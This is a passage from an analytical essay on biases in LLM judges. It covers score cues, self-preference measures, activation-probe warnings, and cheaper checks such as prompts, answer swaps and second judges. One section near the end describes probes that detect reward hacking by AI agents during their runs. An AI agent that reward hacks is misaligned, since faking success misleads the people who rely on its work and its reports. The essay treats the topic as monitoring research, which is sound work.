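A lowered score isn't proof of unfairness, because some cues carry information. If only 19% of previous reviewers rated an answer as high-quality, a sensible person who couldn't check the answer would give it a lower score.

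Xu and colleagues respond to this objection with a second round of human ratings. Three graduate students compared 250 pairs for each of four cues: majority opinion, authority, the author's identity and revision. They rated factual consistency, logic, completeness and overall quality on the first round's five-point scale, where 3 means equal quality. Mean ratings for overall quality were between 2.96 and 2.99, and for every criterion a statistical test ruled out an average difference of 0.3 points or more. The researchers conclude that the judge overreacts, because competent people saw no loss of quality.

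The ratings confirm that the notes don't make the answers worse. This was hardly in doubt, because the prose of the answers is the same in both versions. What a judge should infer from a note is a different matter. The students saw the two versions side by side, so they could tell that the text was identical and that any criticism of one applied equally to the other. The judge sees a single version and has to estimate how good it is. (The paper also doesn't specify how many of the students' pairs contained the unfavourable version of a cue. If favourable ones were mixed in, opposite reactions could have cancelled out.)

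A small calculation shows how much a reasonable grader might lower the score. Suppose good answers deserve an 8 and poor ones a 4, and the grader thinks this answer has a 60% chance of being good. The expected score is 6.4. Suppose also that 10% of good answers and 40% of poor ones get reviews this bad. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the answer is good falls to

0.6 × 0.1 / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.27,

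and the expected score falls to 5.1. With these invented numbers the loss is 1.3 points, not far from the 1.56 that the unfavourable majority note cost on average with Llama. A grader who has checked the answer and is 99% sure that it is good should take off only about 0.1 points. The reasonable penalty therefore depends on how well the grader can judge the answer unaided, and Llama may have had to grade the answers without seeing the questions.

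Other results suggest that Llama doesn't weigh the notes sensibly. A sensible grader would rely on reviewers most for the material it finds hardest to check. Yet the majority note lowered scores by 2.46 points on commonsense questions and 2.13 on school science, compared with 1.38 on graduate-level science and 1.03 on biomedical research. (School mathematics, at 1.21, doesn't fit this pattern.) The favourable majority note also lowered scores, by 0.46 points, although a grader that counts bad reviews against an answer should count good reviews in its favour. The data don't show whether this drop happened because Llama distrusts answers that come with praise.

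The cues also differ in how much useful information they give a grader. A "GPT-2" label is informative if it is true, because GPT-2 is a very weak model. The note that no cited source supports the claims adds little, since the judge can already see that the unaltered forest answer has no citations. An author's extremist views would not affect whether the answer is right about where moss grows.

A better human comparison would show each person only one version, with or without the note, and ask for a score from 1 to 10. If people's scores fell about as much as the judge's, the judge's reaction would look like ordinary inference.

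Even then, someone would have to decide whether the judge may make that inference. A benchmark is supposed to measure the answer alone, and anyone can attach a false note, so a rule against using notes makes sense for benchmarks. Under that rule, even a well-reasoned adjustment is an error. Xu and colleagues accordingly treat such notes as bias cues whatever their content. But the rule would be a bad one for a judge reviewing medical advice that comes with a true note that one of the cited trials never took place.

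### A preference that the answer has earned

Unfair self-preference is hard to identify because a model that writes good answers should often prefer them. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface: Measuring Self-Preference in LLM Judgments*, had Qwen2.5-72B compare its own answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B. Qwen chose its own answers 52.3% of the time, while a panel of three other models chose them 54.5% of the time. By the panel's standard, Qwen was not biased toward its own answers, even though it chose them more than half the time.

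Chen and colleagues therefore subtract the panel's rate from the judge's. In their model, a judge prefers its own answer with probability σ(δ + b), where δ is the difference in quality, b is the bias and σ is the logistic function. Their measure is the average of

σ(δ + b) − σ(δ).

If the answers are equally good and b is 0.5, this gives 0.62 − 0.50 = 0.12. If the judge's answer is much better, with δ = 3, the same bias gives 0.97 − 0.95 = 0.02. The subtraction removes the credit for quality, but the measured bias still depends on how close the two answers are in quality. It also depends on the panel, which agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 pairs.

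For each pair, Barzdukas and colleagues called Llama's choice of its own summary legitimate if a panel agreed and illegitimate if it didn't. Steering with average differences reversed 97% of the illegitimate choices, but also about 90% of the legitimate ones. Steering with a direction found by optimisation instead, with authorship hidden, corrected just as many illegitimate choices, but reversed 47% of the legitimate ones and half of Llama's correct choices of GPT-3.5's summary. Fine-tuning Llama on the panel's choices reversed only about 10% of the sound judgments, but corrected only 49% of the illegitimate choices.

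The human check on these labels is more troubling than the side effects. People reviewed 283 of the panel's decisions and agreed with 80% of them overall, but with only 43.8% on the choices the panel had labeled illegitimate. If they had to pick one of the two summaries, that means they sided with Llama in more than half of the cases the study treats as biased. Many of the corrections may therefore have replaced a better summary with a worse one.

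Even a perfect panel could establish only that a judge wrongly chose its own answer. It couldn't establish that the judge chose the answer because it was its own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* adds a control for this. The researchers took questions on which the judge's answer was worse than a reference answer, and measured how probable the judge was to prefer its own answer anyway. They then replaced that answer with one from another model that was also worse than the reference, and repeated the measurement with the same judge. Self-preference is the average of

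Δ = s(own) − s(other),

where s is the probability that the judge prefers the worse answer. If the judge gives its own wrong answer a probability of 0.60 and another model's wrong answer 0.55, only 0.05 counts as self-preference.

Across 37,448 comparisons, 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained. On MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.5%, only 0.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. GPT-4 was 18 points less likely to choose its own inferior news summary than another model's. Some judges kept a clear preference. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B favored its own wrong answers over other models' by 19.3 points, although this figure comes from 50 questions.

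The choice of measure can even reverse which judge looks more biased. The researchers reused Chen and colleagues' data from AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness. By Chen and colleagues' measure, Qwen2.5-0.5B was heavily biased, with an excess of 41.7 points, while Qwen2.5-14B had an excess of only 2.1. With the control, the smaller model's excess was −0.2 points and the larger one's was 9.2. The smaller model gave its own inferior answers a probability of 49.8%, which is close to chance. Because its answers were rarely the better ones, choosing at random looked like strong self-preference by Chen and colleagues' measure.

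The control is imperfect because two answers can both lose to the reference without being equally convincing, although two stricter ways of matching them gave similar results. It could also hide a preference for a shared style if the substitute answer comes from a closely related model.

Results from newer judges don't settle the question. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote them. For each answer, the researchers took the average rank from the seven other judges and subtracted the rank from the model that wrote it. For example, an answer that the others rank fourth on average and its own model ranks third scores +1. The average score was +1.22 overall and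 positive for all eight judges. Since every judge ranked the same answers, their quality can't explain the gap. Telling the judges which model wrote each answer slightly weakened their preference for their own.

In Chae and colleagues' blind test, by contrast, self-preference almost disappeared once they applied their controls. The remaining advantage was 0.003 points on a seven-point scale excluding two judges whose scores barely varied, and 0.18 points including them.

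The disagreement may arise because Chae and colleagues' judges saw none of the models' own prose, while Ansari and colleagues' judges read complete answers. A model whose training rewarded sources and caveats will tend to write them and to rank answers that contain them highly. It could then favour its own answers, but not because they are its own. Chen and colleagues found some evidence that style plays a role. When they had another model rewrite both sides' answers in one attractive style, the untuned Llama-3.1-8B's excess fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Whether a consistent standard that happens to suit the judge's own work counts as bias depends partly on how bias is defined.

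### What the labels teach a probe

A probe learns whatever definition of bias its labels carry. Suppose a judge prefers its own summary to a rival's. A panel of models prefers the rival's, but a human reader agrees with the judge. The judge is also just as likely to prefer a third model's summary that the panel ranked below the rival's. The label for this case depends entirely on the definition:

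| A choice is biased if… | Label |
|---|---|
| the judge chose its own answer | biased |
| the panel preferred the other answer | biased |
| the human reader preferred the other answer | not biased |
| the judge favours its own answer more than a comparable one | not biased |

A high AUC on any of these labels shows only that the probe can reproduce that label. With Barzdukas and colleagues' labels, even a perfect probe for illegitimate choices would give warnings that people endorsed less than half the time.

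An evaluator's response to a warning should also depend on whether the cause is self-preference or uncertainty. If a judge wrongly chooses its own answers mostly because it is uncertain, a probe trained on those choices will mainly learn to recognise hard questions. The probe could still help find wrong verdicts, but an evaluator who took its warnings as signs of self-preference would choose the wrong remedy. Switching to a judge from another developer can remove self-preference, but the new judge may find the same questions just as hard. An evaluator can check for this by running the probe on pairs that don't include the judge's own answer. If it gives about as many warnings there, it is detecting something other than self-preference.

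Xu and colleagues' outcome labels avoid the problem in the mortgage study because a cue that leaves the score unchanged isn't labeled as lowering it. But the labels class every sufficiently large drop as unfair, so a probe trained on them might also give a warning when a judge rightly marks down an answer after reading a true note about an invented source. Researchers could add such notes to the training data and label the resulting drops as fair. The probe could then learn the difference if the activations contain it. Researchers would first have to decide which notes a judge may use, because that can't be determined from the activations.

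## When should an evaluator use activation warnings instead of cheaper checks?

Activation warnings are most useful to an evaluator who runs an open-weight judge on many answers and has people who can check a few of them. Other evaluators can usually do better with a different prompt, a stronger judge or a second opinion on every grade. An evaluator first needs to work out how many of the warnings would be right, and the AUC alone isn't enough to do that.

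### What an AUC of 0.82 means for 1,000 grades

Xu and colleagues' linear predictor has an AUC of 0.82 on unseen benchmarks. To turn its risk estimates into warnings, an evaluator has to choose a threshold. Suppose the risk estimates follow a normal distribution within each of the two groups, with the same standard deviation. The AUC then determines the distance between the two averages:

d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(0.82) = 1.29 standard deviations,

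where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. An evaluator who accepts false alarms on 10% of the unaffected grades must put the threshold 1.28 standard deviations above their average. That is almost exactly the average for the lowered scores, so about half of them lie above it.

The share of warnings that are right depends on how common lowered scores are:

| False alarms among unaffected grades | Lowered scores caught | If 50 of 1,000 scores are lowered | If 250 of 1,000 scores are lowered |
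|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 8 caught, 10 false alarms (44% right) | 38 caught, 8 false alarms (83% right) |
| 10% | 51% | 25 caught, 95 false alarms (21% right) | 126 caught, 75 false alarms (63% right) |
| 30% | 78% | 39 caught, 285 false alarms (12% right) | 195 caught, 225 false alarms (46% right) |

With 50 lowered scores and a 10% false-alarm rate, a reviewer who checks all 120 flagged grades finds a lowered score in about one of every five, roughly four times the one-in-20 rate from checking grades at random. The reviewer still misses 25 lowered scores among the unflagged grades.

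Xu and colleagues planted the cues themselves, so an evaluator can't use their data to estimate how common lowered scores are in ordinary grading. The AUC may also be lower there. At an AUC of 0.70, the predictor would catch 29% of the lowered scores at the same false-alarm rate. If 50 of 1,000 scores were lowered, it would catch about 15 of them and raise 95 false alarms, so 13% of its warnings would be right.

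The threshold can also fail on new material even if the AUC doesn't change. Suppose every risk estimate rises by half a standard deviation because the new answers are about a different subject. The ranking and the AUC stay the same, but the false-alarm rate rises from 10% to 22%. An evaluator should therefore set the threshold on a few hundred answers of the new kind, preferably ones with no obvious cue.

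Some evaluators don't need warnings about individual grades. To check whether a cue distorts a comparison between two models, an evaluator can add the cue to a sample of each model's answers and measure the average change in grades. If both models' averages fall by about the same amount, the ranking holds regardless of which individual grades changed.

### What can follow a warning

A warning from this predictor is only a probability that the score is too low. It doesn't identify the cue or the number of points lost, which limits what an evaluator can do next:

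| Follow-up | What it requires | Tested together with a predictor? |
|---|---|---|
| Grade again without the cue | Knowing which cue to remove | No |
| Swap the two answers | A pairwise comparison | Not as a response to a warning |
| Use another judge | Scores on a comparable scale | No |
| Ask a human | Reviewers | Yes, on pairs with existing human labels |
| Steer the judge | Activations and a suitable direction | No |

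The most exact remedy is to remove the cue and grade the answer again, but the predictor pools seven kinds of cue, so the evaluator still has to find which one affected the grade. A separate detector for each cue could narrow the search. If the cue is the answer's length or tone, there may be no particular passage to delete.

Formatting is easier to deal with because the evaluator can remove it from every answer before grading, without waiting for a warning. Many judges favor formatted answers. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with headings, lists and other markup. Four of the five strongly preferred the formatted version. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose it 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average.

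Swapping the answers requires one more run of the judge. An evaluator could avoid some of these runs by swapping only the pairs for which a probe predicts a reversal. Shaik and colleagues' probe for Qwen3-8B had an AUC of 0.85 on a benchmark where 37% of the verdicts reversed. Under the same assumptions as before, with a 10% false-alarm rate, it would flag 275 of 1,000 pairs and catch 212 of the 370 reversals, so the evaluator would save 725 runs but miss 158 reversals. With Llama-3.1-8B, where the AUC was 0.62, the probe would catch only a fifth of the reversals. For short judgments, swapping every pair is usually simpler.

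A second opinion from another model is also cheap enough to get on every grade. Soumik estimates that a two-run setup with Gemini 2.5 Flash costs about $0.001 per evaluation, so checking all 1,000 grades would cost about $1. Checking only the 120 flagged grades would save about 88 cents. The saving matters much more when the second opinion comes from a person or from a model that has to work through a long task.

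Using a second judge only on flagged answers can also create a new distortion. Apollo Research (2026) tested judges on 2,904 records of AI coding sessions with deliberately inserted failures and found that some models grade more harshly than others. If the second judge gives every answer one point more than the first would have given without the cue, regrading the flagged answers gives each of the 95 false alarms an undeserved point. An evaluator can prevent this by running both judges on a random sample and correcting for the average difference. A human reviewer who is more lenient than the judge creates the same problem.

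Human review is the only follow-up in the table that researchers have tried together with a predictor, in Mukherjee and Sitaram's abstention tests. Their published recipe needs a correction because, as written, it would send every case to a human. It applies a threshold of 0.75 to both the surface-confound score and the probe's confidence, but it defines confidence as the distance of a probability from one half, which can't exceed 0.5.

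After a warning, asking a person is safer than steering the judge, because 95 of the 120 warnings in the example are false alarms and nobody has measured what steering does to sound scores. Steering is attractive because it is automatic, and Xu and colleagues describe it as a natural extension to steer only when an input activates the bias subspace.

### How the cheaper checks compare

Mukherjee and Sitaram compared their probe with several methods that change only the prompt or combine the judge's outputs. They used six judges and four benchmarks. Answer length strongly predicts the human label on LLMBar and RewardBench 2, but not on JudgeBench or Chatbot Arena.

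| Method | Runs of the judge per pair | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary verdict | 1 | 56.8% |
| Majority of five sampled verdicts | 5 | 58.1% |
| Average of both orders | 2 | 60.0% |
| Prompt that warns against length and position | 1 | 61.7% |
| Probe trained on 256 human labels | 2 | 68.2% |

Of the methods that need little compute, a warning in the prompt works best and adds almost none. Repeated sampling uses the most compute and gains only 1.3 points. It reduces random error, but a judge that consistently gives long answers higher grades will do so in all five samples.

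The probe's lead comes entirely from LLMBar and RewardBench 2, where it beats each of the other methods by 17 to 21 points. On JudgeBench and Chatbot Arena, it trails them by 1 to 5 points. An evaluator whose benchmark has no strong link between length and quality would therefore collect 256 labels and get no improvement over the other methods.

The comparison is also uneven because only the probe learns from the 256 labels that all the methods nominally have. A fairer comparison would be with a classifier that learns from the same labels but sees only the lengths of the answers. Based on the surface-confound scores for the four benchmarks (0.80, 0.96, 0.52 and 0.59), such a classifier would average about 72%, more than the probe. That figure is approximate because the scores may be based on more than 256 labels.

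Someone with labels could also retrain the judge using LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. In Mukherjee and Sitaram's test with four judges and 256 labels, LoRA averaged 72.4% accuracy, compared with 63.4% for the probe and 55.0% for the ordinary verdict. The gap between LoRA and the probe was widest on PKU-SafeRLHF, where the probe lowered accuracy and LoRA raised it to 75.3%.

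With 3,349 labels, retraining all the weights of a judge with 24 billion parameters lowered its score from 70.0% to 65.9%, mostly because of a large drop on safety questions, while a probe on the original judge reached 75.3%. The researchers used standard settings without tuning them, and they don't claim that a probe beats well-tuned training. The probe's clear advantage is its size, since its 41 learned numbers take up 164 bytes, compared with 94 gigabytes for the retrained model. The probe is easier to build and store, but using it takes about as much computation, because both need two runs of the judge per pair.

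Better verdicts matter most when they become training data for another model. Mukherjee and Sitaram labelled the same pairs of answers using a judge's verdicts, the probe and human choices, then trained small models on each set of labels. On LLMBar, a model trained on the verdicts picked the better answer in 46% of new pairs, compared with 79% for the probe's labels and 83% for the human ones. That test had 80 pairs, though, and a model that only preferred short answers would also do well on it. On RewardBench 2, the probe's labels raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points.

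#### Prompts and swaps on stronger judges

Soumik's broader study of the cheaper checks compares nine strategies, including a plain prompt, on judges from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The table shows the judges' agreement with human labels. "Combined" means the judge reasons step by step, uses a scoring rubric and sees the answers in both orders.

| Judge | MT-Bench: plain | MT-Bench: swap | MT-Bench: combined | LLMBar: plain | LLMBar: swap | LLMBar: reasoning |
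|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 76.0% | 83.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 70.0% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 62.3% | 76.4% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 60.0% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 78.5% | 83.0% |

The combined strategy helped three judges on MT-Bench and made no clear difference to the other two. The paper gives both two and three as the number of gains that survive a correction for multiple comparisons, but both counts include the combined strategy's gains for Claude and Flash. Flash, a cheap model, had the best result, at about a fifteenth of the cost of Claude with the same strategy.

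Swapping the answer order lowered agreement for every judge on LLMBar, partly because of how Soumik scored the results. When a judge's verdicts in the two orders disagree, Soumik records a tie, which counts as an error because one answer in LLMBar is always better. An evaluator could instead treat the disagreement as a warning and withhold the verdict. This warning requires no activations, labels or training.

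The results also suggest that choosing a better judge can work as well as probing a weak one. Mukherjee and Sitaram's 50 open judges averaged 48.3% on the adversarial part of LLMBar, and the activation probe raised this to 84.6%. In Soumik's test, Flash reached 80.0% with a plain prompt and Claude reached 87.0% by reasoning first. Neither needed labelled examples. The two studies used different samples from LLMBar, so their numbers aren't strictly comparable. But all of Soumik's judges are at least a year old, and stronger ones are available in late 2026.

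Reasoning may help strong judges less. Apollo Research found that a high reasoning setting substantially improved small and mid-sized judges but barely changed the strongest ones, possibly because Apollo's output format already required a detailed justification.

#### Asking the judge how sure it is

The simplest warning is the judge's own statement of confidence. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) compared it with a linear probe that predicts whether a verdict is right. They trained the probe on last-token activations from judges that reason before giving a verdict, using about 23,000 pairs with known answers.

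On JudgeBench, the probe separated right from wrong verdicts with an AUC between 0.52 and 0.71, depending on the judge. For six of the seven judges, the AUC of the judge's stated confidence differed from the probe's by less than 0.03, and for one of those six it was higher. An evaluator who wants to find the most doubtful verdicts would therefore gain little from the probe.

The probe's main advantage is calibration, meaning that verdicts with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. On JudgeBench, the average gap between confidence and accuracy for Llama 70B was 7.7 percentage points with the probe and 14.5 with the model's stated confidence. Better calibration makes it easier to choose a threshold. On RewardBench, an easier test, the probe's confidence was too low, and its gap was larger than that of stated confidence (6.7 points compared with 4.5). The probe needs about a tenth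 of the computation of sampling ten verdicts and measuring how often they agree, but asking the model for its confidence takes about as little.

### Who can read the activations

The predictor requires very little computation for anyone who can read the activations, whether they use an open-weight judge or provide a closed one. Llama's 64 projections take about 260,000 multiplications per answer, while the model performs roughly 8 billion for every token of the prompt. The evaluator also needs software that can extract the activations during a run.

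Building the predictor takes more work. In Xu and colleagues' setup, the judge grades one original and seven altered answers for each training and tuning question, which comes to about 14,400 judgments but requires no human labels. The researchers put the total computation for their activation experiments at about 1,400 hours on A100 processors, but this includes the steering searches and work on other models. The effort makes sense for a judge that will grade hundreds of thousands of answers, but much less for one that will grade a few thousand.

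Xu and colleagues describe every feature as a projection or distance calculated from the judge's activations on the input in question, so their predictor can't work on a new answer without activations. This contradicts their suggestion that it suits settings where activations are available when the evaluator first studies the judge but not during later use. An evaluator could instead train a text classifier to imitate the predictor, but the paper doesn't test one. It also doesn't test whether activations from an open judge can predict the lowered scores of a closed judge.

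An outside evaluator of a closed judge therefore has to work with its outputs. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes three checks that Google recommends. The first is to grade the same output several times and measure how much the scores vary. Large variation suggests that the rubric is too vague, but a consistently biased judge can still give similar scores each time.

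The second check compares the judge with human experts and corrects for chance agreement. Suppose 90 of 100 answers are acceptable and the judge approves all 100. It agrees with the experts 90% of the time without having found a single bad answer. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of this kind, is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. Here both are 0.9, so kappa is zero.

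The third is to use several judges, either by giving each a single criterion or by running at least two different models on the same output. Apollo Research found that ensembling beats resampling, which supports using different models rather than running one model repeatedly. But using different models won't expose a bias they share.

Google's checks don't include the matched-pair test, which works on any judge that accepts text. If the provider also returns the probability of each possible verdict, the evaluator can build a predictor from those probabilities. The results may vary a lot between judges, as they did for Shaik and colleagues' predictor that didn't use activations.

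### Activation monitors outside grading

Activation monitors look more practical for the related problem of reward hacking, which means satisfying a task's measure of success without doing the task as intended, for example by copying a memorised solution. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking while an agent is working. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, found an internal direction for reward hacking from the average differences between simple, artificial code examples. It reports that its probes catch cases that a language model misses when reading the agent's reasoning.

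The case for a probe is stronger for agents than for judges, partly because of cost. An agent can produce millions of tokens, and Goodfire calls using a second model to read all of them "slow and prohibitively expensive". A judge's prompt is often short enough that a second opinion costs a tenth of a cent.

The value of activation warnings also depends on how common the problem is. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of the runs it examined, across three open models and three benchmarks. If 50% of cases are bad, about 83% of the warnings from a probe with an AUC of 0.82 and a 10% false-alarm rate would be correct, compared with 21% if only 5% of cases are bad. These percentages are calculated using the AUC of Xu and colleagues' predictor, not measured on Goodfire's probes.

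Goodfire hopes developers will be able to monitor every training run this way. It proposes pausing a run when a probe detects a hack, or fixing the tasks that encourage it. The studies of judges are at an earlier stage, because they measure predictors on benchmarks and none describes one in routine use.

### After the judge is updated

A probe depends on the exact model whose activations it was trained on. Radharapu and colleagues warn that retraining or fine-tuning a judge may change what its activations contain, so the probe may need retraining. The old probe can fail even if the new judge gives nearly the same verdicts, because the same information may lie along a different direction in the activations. This failure is easy to miss because the old probe will still produce a probability for every answer.

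After each change to the model, the prompt or the answer format, an evaluator can check whether the warnings still work by having the judge score a fixed set of matched pairs. The evaluator then recalculates the AUC and the false-alarm rate at the existing threshold. With 200 unaffected answers, a true false-alarm rate of 10% will usually measure between 6% and 14%, so a rise to 20% would be fairly clear. If only the false-alarm rate has changed, a new threshold may be enough, but a lower AUC means the predictor needs retraining.

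When the judge changes, retraining Xu and colleagues' predictor means repeating the 14,400 judgments, because its labels depend on how that judge responds. Mukherjee and Sitaram's probes need new activations but can keep their labels, which are people's choices between two answers. If the judge is closed, the provider has to do this work. An outside evaluator may not know that the model has changed, so it helps to run the same matched pairs at regular intervals and compare the scores.
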